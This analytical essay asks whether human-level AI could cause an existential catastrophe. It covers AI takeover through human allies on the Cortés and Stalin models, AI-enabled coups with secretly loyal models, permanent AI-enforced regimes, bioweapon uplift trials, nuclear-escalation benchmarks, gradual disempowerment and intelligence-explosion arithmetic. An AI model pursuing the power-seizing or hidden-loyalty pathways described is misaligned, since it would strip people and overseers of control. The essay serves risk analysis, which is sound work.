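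The exercises also help locate the disagreement with Steckler. RAND told participants to assume that vulnerabilities would be similar to today's, so they still had an army to call on. Robots and power systems were at risk, but the attackers didn't command warships and bombers. An AI in this position could cause chaos, but to rule anyone it would need to win over some of the people with weapons.

### Small forces that won

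Shulman thinks the Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how an AI might seize power while it still needs humans. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Most of the people who overthrew the empire were its local enemies. They joined the Spaniards because Spanish weapons won battles, and the Spaniards later subjugated them too. Patel points out that the British East India Company did something similar in India by siding with one kingdom against another.

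Shulman took the comparison from Kokotajlo, then an employee of OpenAI, whose examples also include Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Afonso seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a small fleet. All three men had better weapons than most of their enemies, but they were no more intelligent than the people they defeated.

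These conquests are good evidence that a small group can sometimes gain power over millions without overwhelming superiority. But we remember them because they succeeded. In 1528, another Spaniard, Pánfilo de Narváez, landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. Cortés also benefited from smallpox, which killed huge numbers of Aztecs during the war, and he could get ships, horses and reinforcements from other Spaniards.

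An AI would know far more about its opponents than Cortés knew about the Aztecs, because their history and much of their correspondence would be online. But they would also know a great deal about AI and own the computers it ran on. Most importantly, they would have other human-level AIs, whereas the Aztecs had no steel weapons or horses of their own. The comparison works best for the first AI of its kind, before anybody else has one, and badly for a world where AI progress has stopped and everybody has had time to catch up.

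Joseph Stalin is a better precedent for that world, because he had no technological advantage. In 1922 he became General Secretary of the Soviet Communist Party, a job his rivals regarded as mostly administrative. It gave him influence over appointments, which he used to fill the party with people who owed their positions to him. Lenin advised the party to remove him, but it didn't. Stalin allied with some of his rivals against others, and had defeated them all by the end of the decade.

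AIs that handled hiring, records and schedules for a government might gain influence in the same way, and ordinary political skill might be enough. But Stalin took over a state that was already a one-party dictatorship, and only one country. An AI would also have trouble holding office, so it would need a person to act for it, and that person might have other plans.

An AI that seized power would also have to keep it. Patel asked why the Taliban and the Viet Cong had defeated the United States with old weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position, but that ethical, legal and political limits stopped them from doing what was needed to suppress the resistance. He thinks that better targeting gave the United States a casualty ratio of about 100 to 1 in its invasions of Iraq, and that AI would improve targeting further. However, Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest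 Chapter In American Military Muddling*, judges that air power failed in the war on Iran even with AI's help.

Shulman also thinks that a rebellion like the Taliban's would be hopeless against an AI that already controlled a country. Billions of smartphones have cameras and microphones, and AIs could watch and listen through all of them. Humans could never do this because it would take too many people, but human-level AIs could if there were enough copies. It might therefore be easier for them to keep power than to get it.

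## Could people use human-level AI to cause an existential catastrophe?

Human-level AI could help a president who wanted to be a dictator, or a terrorist, cause an existential catastrophe without having any aims of its own, or any power beyond what its users gave it. The president would already command an army, and the terrorist would already want to kill people. An AI that wanted to rule the world itself would have to get weapons and helpers before anyone stopped it.

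Even if human-level AI can't take over the world or cause human extinction, people using it might. Amodei worries about terrorists using AI, but he thinks governments and other established powers using it to gain control are probably a substantially bigger concern.

### Ruling without other people's help

Even the most ruthless rulers have needed a lot of people to cooperate. Soldiers must be willing to shoot protesters, and officials to carry out orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years, and he was executed three days later.

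Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check on power, because a leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems wouldn't need to persuade anyone. A head of state might openly deploy AI systems that obeyed him instead of the law. Somebody at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone, and the government might then use that model in its ministries and army. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI that was very good at hacking or designing weapons.

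Human-level AI could help someone stage a coup if it controlled enough drones or robots. It could give them soldiers who are about as good as ordinary ones and never refuse an order. The army wouldn't have to be fully automated. Muammar Gaddafi seized Libya in 1969 with about 70 soldiers while the king was abroad. This weakens Steckler's argument that armies won't automate enough for a takeover, because a president would only have to replace the part of the army that might disobey, while a rogue AI would have to defeat or deter the army.

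Exclusive access, by contrast, depends on being ahead of everyone else. In *New 80k problem profile*, a summary of her later article on extreme concentrations of power, Hadshar expects automation to make human labour less valuable and to let small groups command large AI workforces. It might also give one developer a huge advantage over the rest, but she expects that only if there is an intelligence explosion.

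Cotra's argument on Planned Obsolescence that companies could overpower nations depends heavily on such an explosion. The leading companies are now within a few months of each other, so their products are fairly interchangeable. If AI were improving very rapidly, a lead of a few months could make one company's AI vastly more powerful than any other. The government might then be able to defend itself against the company only by using the company's own AI. If that AI obeyed the chief executive, Cotra says, it would be as though foreign double agents ran the whole government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

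If progress stopped at human level, other companies would catch up and most of this danger would disappear. But governments would still depend on AI that somebody else had trained, and it might have secret loyalties. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking both. Once everyone had equally good AI, the sales requirement would matter much less, but the training requirement would matter as much as before.

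Someone who used AI to seize power might lose that power to the AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the leader of such a coup would have to trust the AI with power, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, the coup would have brought it close to taking over. But if the AI handed power to the person who asked for it, that would be some evidence that its developers had made it do what its user wanted.

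### Could the regime be permanent?

Unlike a dictatorship in one country, one person ruling the world forever would be an existential catastrophe, even though a human would still be making the decisions.

Permanence is a demanding standard. If a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century but only a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need an annual risk of about 0.07%:

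0.9993^1000 ≈ 0.50

Dictators die, their successors quarrel, and later generations have different beliefs. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how AI might solve these problems for a regime. The rulers could write a constitution, train an AI to understand and enforce it, and give the AI enough power to do so. They could keep copies of the AI in several places so that nobody could destroy them all. The enforcing AIs might change as they learned, so the regime could periodically reload the original to check them. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution.

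Human-level AI could probably do most of this work, since judges and police officers already enforce laws with human abilities. Many copies of it could also carry out the kind of mass surveillance that Shulman describes.

The difficult part for the regime would be making an AI with exactly the right loyalties and then trusting it for centuries. A mistake in its training might not show up until long after the people who could have corrected it had died. The regime would therefore need a reliable way to prevent misalignment, which AI companies don't have.

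Other mechanisms on Forethought's list would require far more advanced technology, so they are much less relevant to a world where AI stays at human level. For example, a ruler might stop ageing, people might choose their children's beliefs, and whoever settled other star systems first might be able to defend them indefinitely. Forethought thinks there is more than a one in three chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years, and expects many such mechanisms to arrive in quick succession if technology then advances explosively.

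However, halting AI progress would also protect a dictatorship. New technology has often destabilized rulers, and if AI never got smarter, no rebel could build a better AI than the government's. Weapons, medicine and computers could keep improving, so some upheaval would still be possible. A reader of Forethought's article also asked what would happen if several institutions like this had conflicting values. They might fight or compete forever, in which case none of them would determine the future on its own.

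A regime would also have to control the whole world. Amodei compares a war between the only country with powerful AI and countries without it to a war between humans and mice. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, because its AI might find and destroy submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. But he is describing AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses", and he assumes that other countries have nothing like it. If every country had human-level AI, none would have this kind of advantage.

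An existential catastrophe may not require world conquest, though. Amodei also imagines a balance of power among several governments with equally good AI, where none can defeat the others but each represses its own people. George Orwell described a world divided like this in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Using human-level AI to make dictatorship permanent seems to be the most serious way that people could misuse it, because this needs neither a weapon that kills everyone nor better AI than a rival's. To cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to end freedom in every major country, and a single country that stayed free could shelter exiles and help rebels elsewhere. It is therefore much more likely to produce a few very durable national dictatorships than a permanent world dictatorship. But if AI progress stopped, a world dictatorship would have a long time to develop, and every generation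 of governments would be tempted to try.

### Biological weapons

Killing a great many people takes both motive and ability, and Amodei thinks the two seldom occur together. Someone who could create a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while most people who would like to release one don't have the skill to make it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted mass deaths and had educated members, but its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Amodei fears that AI could give any angry loner the ability of an expert.

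The best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus.

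Only four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. AI users often got wrong answers about materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

AI may still have helped people in the trial. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and on one, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

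The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had assumed when planning it that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Amodei reports that Anthropic's own measurements from mid-2025 suggested a larger effect, with AI perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the trial's range, but tripling is outside it. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. The trial tested complete beginners doing physical work, and people with some scientific training might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

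Even a modest increase in each attempt's chance of success could matter if enough people tried. Suppose that 1,000 people in a generation would attempt to release a plague, and that each had a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%. It would rise to 13% if AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 26% if AI made each attempt three times as likely. Nobody knows how many people would try. Amodei admits that the people most likely to want to release a plague may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he thinks it would be unwise to rely on that.

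Models have improved a great deal since the trial. By January 2026, Amodei thought they were probably close to being able to take someone with a science degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process if companies removed the safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that the tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

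The two thresholds roughly correspond to a global catastrophe and an existential one. An attack with a known disease could kill millions, but humanity has survived every known disease. Extinction would probably require something new, and Vermeer's team couldn't rule out that an engineered disease might reach everyone. Amodei gives the example of "mirror life", hypothetical organisms that might be indigestible to all life on Earth and could, in the worst case, crowd it out. Scientists might be able to create mirror bacteria within one to a few decades. Amodei thinks AI could bring this forward, but only if it were far more capable than today's.

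Human experts can design new pathogens, so AI that only matched them could still make novel weapons more common. If AI progress stopped at that level, the models would become cheaper and spread to people no company could monitor. Defences would also improve, through better vaccines, air filters and checks on orders for synthetic genes. Amodei is pessimistic about defences keeping up, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination takes a lot of organising. Biological weapons therefore seem to pose a serious direct risk of global catastrophe and a much smaller risk of extinction.

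### Nuclear war

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions by interpreting intelligence and proposing responses. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow things down so that tempers can cool. Fast AI advice might speed things up instead.

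In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested what eight language models recommended in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to those 76. Threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option on some attempts but not others. A general who got a different recommendation by asking again would have good reason to distrust both. The models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though this may partly reflect real differences in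 policy.

Models escalate much more readily in games that last many turns. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn they announced an intention and then chose an action that didn't have to match it. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, Gemini in 79% and Claude in 86%. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, and in two of those a random accident built into the game had made GPT-5.2's choice more extreme.

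The options included eight kinds of concession, and no model chose one. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so at some point in about 28% of such games:

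1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28

That still leaves most of the gap unexplained. Payne's models were trying to win a game, and every game had a winner, unlike a nuclear war. Jensen's models had to pick from a short list, and when some questions added "none of the above", they chose it in 19% of escalation answers. Neither study shows what happens when officials can question the advice.

It is also hard to say whether AI advice would be worse than human advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, but they cite a US–China wargame without nuclear weapons in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. People can be cautious in ways that are difficult to train. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An AI might have done the same, or it might have followed the procedure.

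This danger doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable. If progress stopped, armies would have time to test the models and learn their weaknesses, but they might also come to rely on the models more. The evidence so far is a reason to keep current models away from decisions about nuclear weapons, but we can infer little from it about how often wars would occur.

Even a large increase in the risk of nuclear war would raise existential risk by much less, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If AI raised the chance of nuclear war this century from 10% to 15%, and one such war in a hundred ended civilisation for good, existential risk would rise by 0.05 percentage points, while the chance of a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people would rise by 5 points.

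## Could humanity lose control gradually, without a takeover?

Some researchers think humanity could lose control of its future through many small changes that each seem reasonable or at least bearable, without any human or AI doing something as drastic as staging a coup or releasing a plague. If they are right, human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe even if it always obeyed its users and nobody used it to seize power.

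### Many small disruptions

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. The decisive hypothesis is that the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock sets off an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does serious damage.

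The disruptions make each other worse because the economy, politics and the military depend on each other. An error in one AI system can spread to other systems that use its output, much as the failure of one power station can bring down a grid. Governments that increase surveillance provoke resistance, which gives them a reason to increase surveillance again. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to correct itself.

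In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

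None of this requires superintelligence, or even AI that matches people at everything. Whether the damage leads to collapse depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage a year to a society that would collapse at 100 points, and people repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 points, because 10% of 50 is 5, so the society never collapses. If people repair only 4% a year, the damage heads towards 125 points and passes 100 after about 40 years. Kasirzadeh expects self-correction to weaken, but she doesn't estimate where the threshold lies. She therefore describes how a collapse could happen without showing that it's likely.

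Civilisations have also collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect that the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years.

### Why institutions serve people

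*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that might look like success, with a growing economy and little crime. In the formula for D, this outcome would belong to G, a permanent loss without a civilisation-scale disaster, while Kasirzadeh's collapse belongs to C.

Governments and companies mostly provide things that people want, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. But Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI did the work, people would lose the protection that comes from being needed. Deliberate steering would also become less effective, since a strike by workers nobody needs achieves nothing. This could happen even if every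 AI did exactly what its developers intended.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. Companies sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody pays them to work. If companies used AI instead of workers, that pay would go to whoever owned the AI. Companies that kept their human staff would lose business to companies that didn't. Fewer people would train for jobs that AI was about to take, which would make human workers easier to replace.

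People might stay comfortable while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues often assume that AI does nearly all mental work more efficiently than people. But an AI that is no better than an accountant could still replace one if it's cheaper. If human-level AI keeps getting cheaper to run, it could replace most people who work at computers, even if it never gets any smarter.

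Human-level AI probably couldn't replace all workers. In the economic model of *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), if AI can do only some essential tasks, people move into the remaining ones and earn high wages there. Labour's share of income in the model falls to zero when human thinking is no longer essential and AI keeps improving beyond the human level. Without much better robots, human-level AI would leave people a lot of physical work, although former office workers would have to learn to do it.

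One objection to the idea of gradual loss of control is that machines have been replacing workers for two centuries without making people powerless. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites an estimate that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. At that rate, it would take more than four centuries to fall from 60% to zero. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate, and AI can increasingly do both.

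This reply seems right about office work, and it makes the historical rate a poor guide. Early warning signs might also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment can rise gradually and then jump once AI firms can produce more cheaply than human ones. People might therefore have much less time to react than the word "gradual" suggests.

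### Culture and the state

Culture has also depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that destroyed its believers would tend to disappear with them. If AIs wrote, recommended and repeated most content, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the minor example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

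AI at or below human level could produce most of a society's entertainment and news, since it is cheap and can tailor content to each person. A more extreme prediction is that culture will change too fast for people to follow, which requires AIs that think much faster than people or a very large number of them. People might keep some influence over culture by paying for content that serves them well. But culture shapes what people want, so their spending may not be an independent check on it.

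Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical work suggesting that states' need for taxes, officials and soldiers encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly, and human-level AI could replace many of its officials and police, including those who might have refused an unjust order.

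The comparison with oil is useful but doesn't show that democracy would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government comes to depend less on its taxpayers, although Norway still needs Norwegians to work and serve in its army.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the three changes would reinforce each other. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income is the natural remedy for lost wages, but it would make people depend on the state just as it stopped needing them. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Countries that refused to replace people with AI might fall behind those that did.

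### How capable would the AI have to be?

Critch and Krueger raised an earlier version of this worry in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They argued that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence, though they thought the AI of 2020 was too limited to do so. Krueger later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

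They call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people couldn't stop it, even if they all agreed to try. They suggest that any of three abilities might be enough:

- doing science and engineering better than the world's top experts combined
- copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to intervene
- persuading or manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources

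An AI that outperformed all the world's top scientists would be superintelligent, so that example doesn't help the case against premise 1. The other examples might require less capable AI. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can kill a much more intelligent organism by copying itself, and that one man's speeches did much to bring about the Holocaust. But a virus finds everything it needs inside its host, while AI needs chips from a few very complicated factories. Hitler also had a party, a state and an army, in addition to his speeches.

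Critch and Krueger's economic scenario is more relevant to human-level AI. Idealistic people set up AI-run companies, perhaps to make supply chains more efficient, and similar companies spread to mining and oil drilling. If these companies could eventually sustain and expand an economy without people, people would have nothing to offer them in trade. The companies' pollution and use of resources could then make the Earth uninhabitable, though nobody had planned it.

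Human-level AIs might be able to manage such companies, but they would still need robots to replace the people who maintain today's machines. This is Cotra's self-sufficiency milestone, except that AIs would reach it through ordinary business, so there would be no plot to discover. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's later estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. He didn't assume that AI progress would stop, so his estimate is more relevant to T than to D.

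Sienicki and Sienicki also deny that catastrophe requires superintelligence. They point out that when many organisations build on the same model, one flaw can cause the same mistake in many places. They add that people can keep formal control without being able to use it. An official may approve decisions she can't evaluate, and a hospital may be free to switch off its AI but have no acceptable way to treat patients without it. AI of ordinary ability could create this kind of dependence.

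Even an AI that only gives advice might gain control of a person's decisions. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), this happens as the user stops second-guessing the AI, so the danger comes from its persistence, not its intelligence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. If those teams win business while their work reflects human values less and less, the economy could start to drift away from those values before AI reaches human level.

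### Agents that serve their users badly together

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether AI agents that each serve one person produce good results for the group. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users competed for something scarce. In every setting, separate agents did worse overall than a single agent that served everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. Among GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 82% took some action in teams of four, but only 25% in teams of sixteen.

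In another experiment, 17 to 52 agents tried to get urgent patients into a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. Clearer instructions raised their success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent.

These results support the idea that AIs can each try to help their own users and still produce a bad outcome for all those users. They provide very little evidence about whole societies, because the simulations involved a few dozen agents at most and had no elections, police forces or bankruptcies. Paliskara and colleagues compared the teams with a single AI, not with groups of people, who also share things badly.

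The remedies would also be hard to copy outside an experiment. A researcher can give every agent the same instructions, but nobody can do this for every company and government. Putting one AI in charge of everything might improve coordination, but it would also remove most of the remaining human control.

### Would people notice and stop it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens disempowerment but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or freedoms tend to organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Professionals who lose work to AI may be better at organising than those workers were. Countries will also respond differently, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment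 would be uniform across the world.

History only partly supports Jedlička. The machine-breakers didn't stop mechanization, but workers later gained a great deal of power through strikes and votes. Strikes worked because employers needed the workers, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI in 2023 for the same reason. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, protest is most effective before AI has replaced the protesters, but rising wages might keep people content until then. Jedlička also warns that humanity's past escapes don't guarantee future ones, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

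Differences between countries are a better reason for optimism, because disempowerment would not be global if one major country kept people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a country to fall behind. It would certainly be poorer, but a nuclear-armed country could probably withstand that, especially if its rivals' AI had stopped improving.

### Would owners and voters keep control?

Even if AI did all the work, people would still own the companies and elect the governments. Shareholders today rarely understand what their companies do, yet they receive the profits. People could have AIs invest for them, and voters could tax those who owned the most.

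Defenders of the gradual account reply that ownership isn't very secure in a period of rapid change. England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting far ahead. Property also depends on courts and police. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives on dividends may have no other income if she loses her shares.

Legal control can also become a formality. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say over how the government spends it. Yet British kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed in 1649. Many members of Parliament also wanted power, whereas obedient AIs wouldn't. So if ordinary people lost control to obedient AI, a small group of owners or officials would probably gain it, which is closer to a seizure of power by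 people than to rule by AI.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, guesses in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He asks whether people could deal with the gradual problems as they emerge, whereas by the time a coup or an AI takeover is visibly coming, it may be too late. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-behaved AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That is a fair point as long as people can take the decisions back, since delegation becomes disempowerment only when they can't.

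Davidson's comparison isn't specific to AI that stays at human level. If progress stopped there, sudden takeovers would become less likely, but humanity could keep growing more dependent on AI for generations. Gradual loss of control would then probably make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even if the total was small.

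## How does human-level AI create risk by speeding up AI development?

Dictatorship, plague and a gradual loss of control would all remain possible even if AI never got any smarter, but companies are trying to make it smarter and increasingly use AI to do so. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

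Good's machine is superintelligent from the start, so his argument doesn't apply directly to human-level AI. Later versions of the argument start with AI that is only as good as the researchers AI companies employ today. Those researchers already improve AI every year, and a company with human-level AI could run far more copies of it than it has staff. Progress would keep accelerating only if the speedup from better AI more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

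### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard model of research that makes this question precise. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and let R be research effort. The software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

Here λ describes how much progress speeds up with extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate each other's work. β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better.

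While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is bigger than β. Researchers usually express this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

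Take λ = 1 and software that needs six months to double for the first time. If r is 2, then β is 0.5, and every doubling of A makes the growth rate about 1.41 times higher. The next doublings take about 4.2 and 3 months. If r is 0.5, then β is 2, every doubling of A halves the growth rate, and the next doublings take 12 and 24 months. Small differences in r add up quickly:

| r | Second and third doublings | Time for software to become 32 times as good |
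|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 and 3 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 and 4.8 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 6 and 6 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 12 and 24 months | 15.5 years |

If r stayed at 2, the formula would give infinitely good software after about 20 months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall as the software approaches some limit, and nobody knows how far away the limit is.

Automating research could still be dangerous if r is below 1. If a company suddenly added a million AI researchers to a few thousand human ones, its software would improve much faster for a while before progress slowed. That might be enough to take AI well past human level.

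### How large is r?

Nobody has observed AI research done entirely by AI, so estimates of r come from the past results of human researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) review this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One of the better estimates, from researchers at Epoch AI, is about 1.4 for image recognition software. Eth and Davidson conclude that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips.

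Davidson and Tom Houlden later guessed in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) that r will be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first takes over the research, with a median of 1.2. In the six-month example, the second doubling would take 17 months if r were 0.4 and less than four if it were 3.6. They think an explosion is about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten years into less than one.

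The evidence behind these guesses is thin. The older studies looked at programs much narrower than today's language models, and the two that involved machine learning covered only ten years and four years. Researchers also gained computing power for their experiments during that time, so some of the progress attributed to their effort probably came from the added computing power. Davidson and Houlden's range includes values above and below 1, the threshold that determines whether progress accelerates.

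### Experiments need chips

AI researchers would need computing power to test their ideas, and the model above leaves this out. Suppose instead that research effort depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments:

R = √(researchers × computing power)

If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises R by only about 41%, which halves the effective value of r. An r of 2 becomes 1, and Davidson and Houlden's value of 1.2 becomes 0.6. If researchers could do nothing without more experiments, adding researchers would not raise R.

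*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers can stand in for chips, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the simpler version of the analysis, researchers and chips could replace each other, but when the analysis allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models, each needed the other.

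Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around the shortage of chips. They might learn more from small experiments or choose large ones more carefully, and efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. This seems plausible for some problems, but an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a big one. The shortage is a strong reason to doubt that software alone would drive rapid progress for years, but a weaker reason to doubt a large acceleration, since companies are also buying more chips.

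### Skills that need practice

Reed (2026) makes a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly lead to an AI that is good at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice, but no record of anyone doing the work step by step. Claude can write fluently about strategy for the card game Dominion without being much good at playing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. A better learning method wouldn't help with the other jobs if there were nothing to learn from.

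Reed also doubts that AIs could make up for this with simulations, because they couldn't tell whether they were really improving. On a well-known coding test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as whether customers will buy a product. He therefore expects superintelligence to require years of using AI throughout the economy, which would give everyone else time to see it coming.

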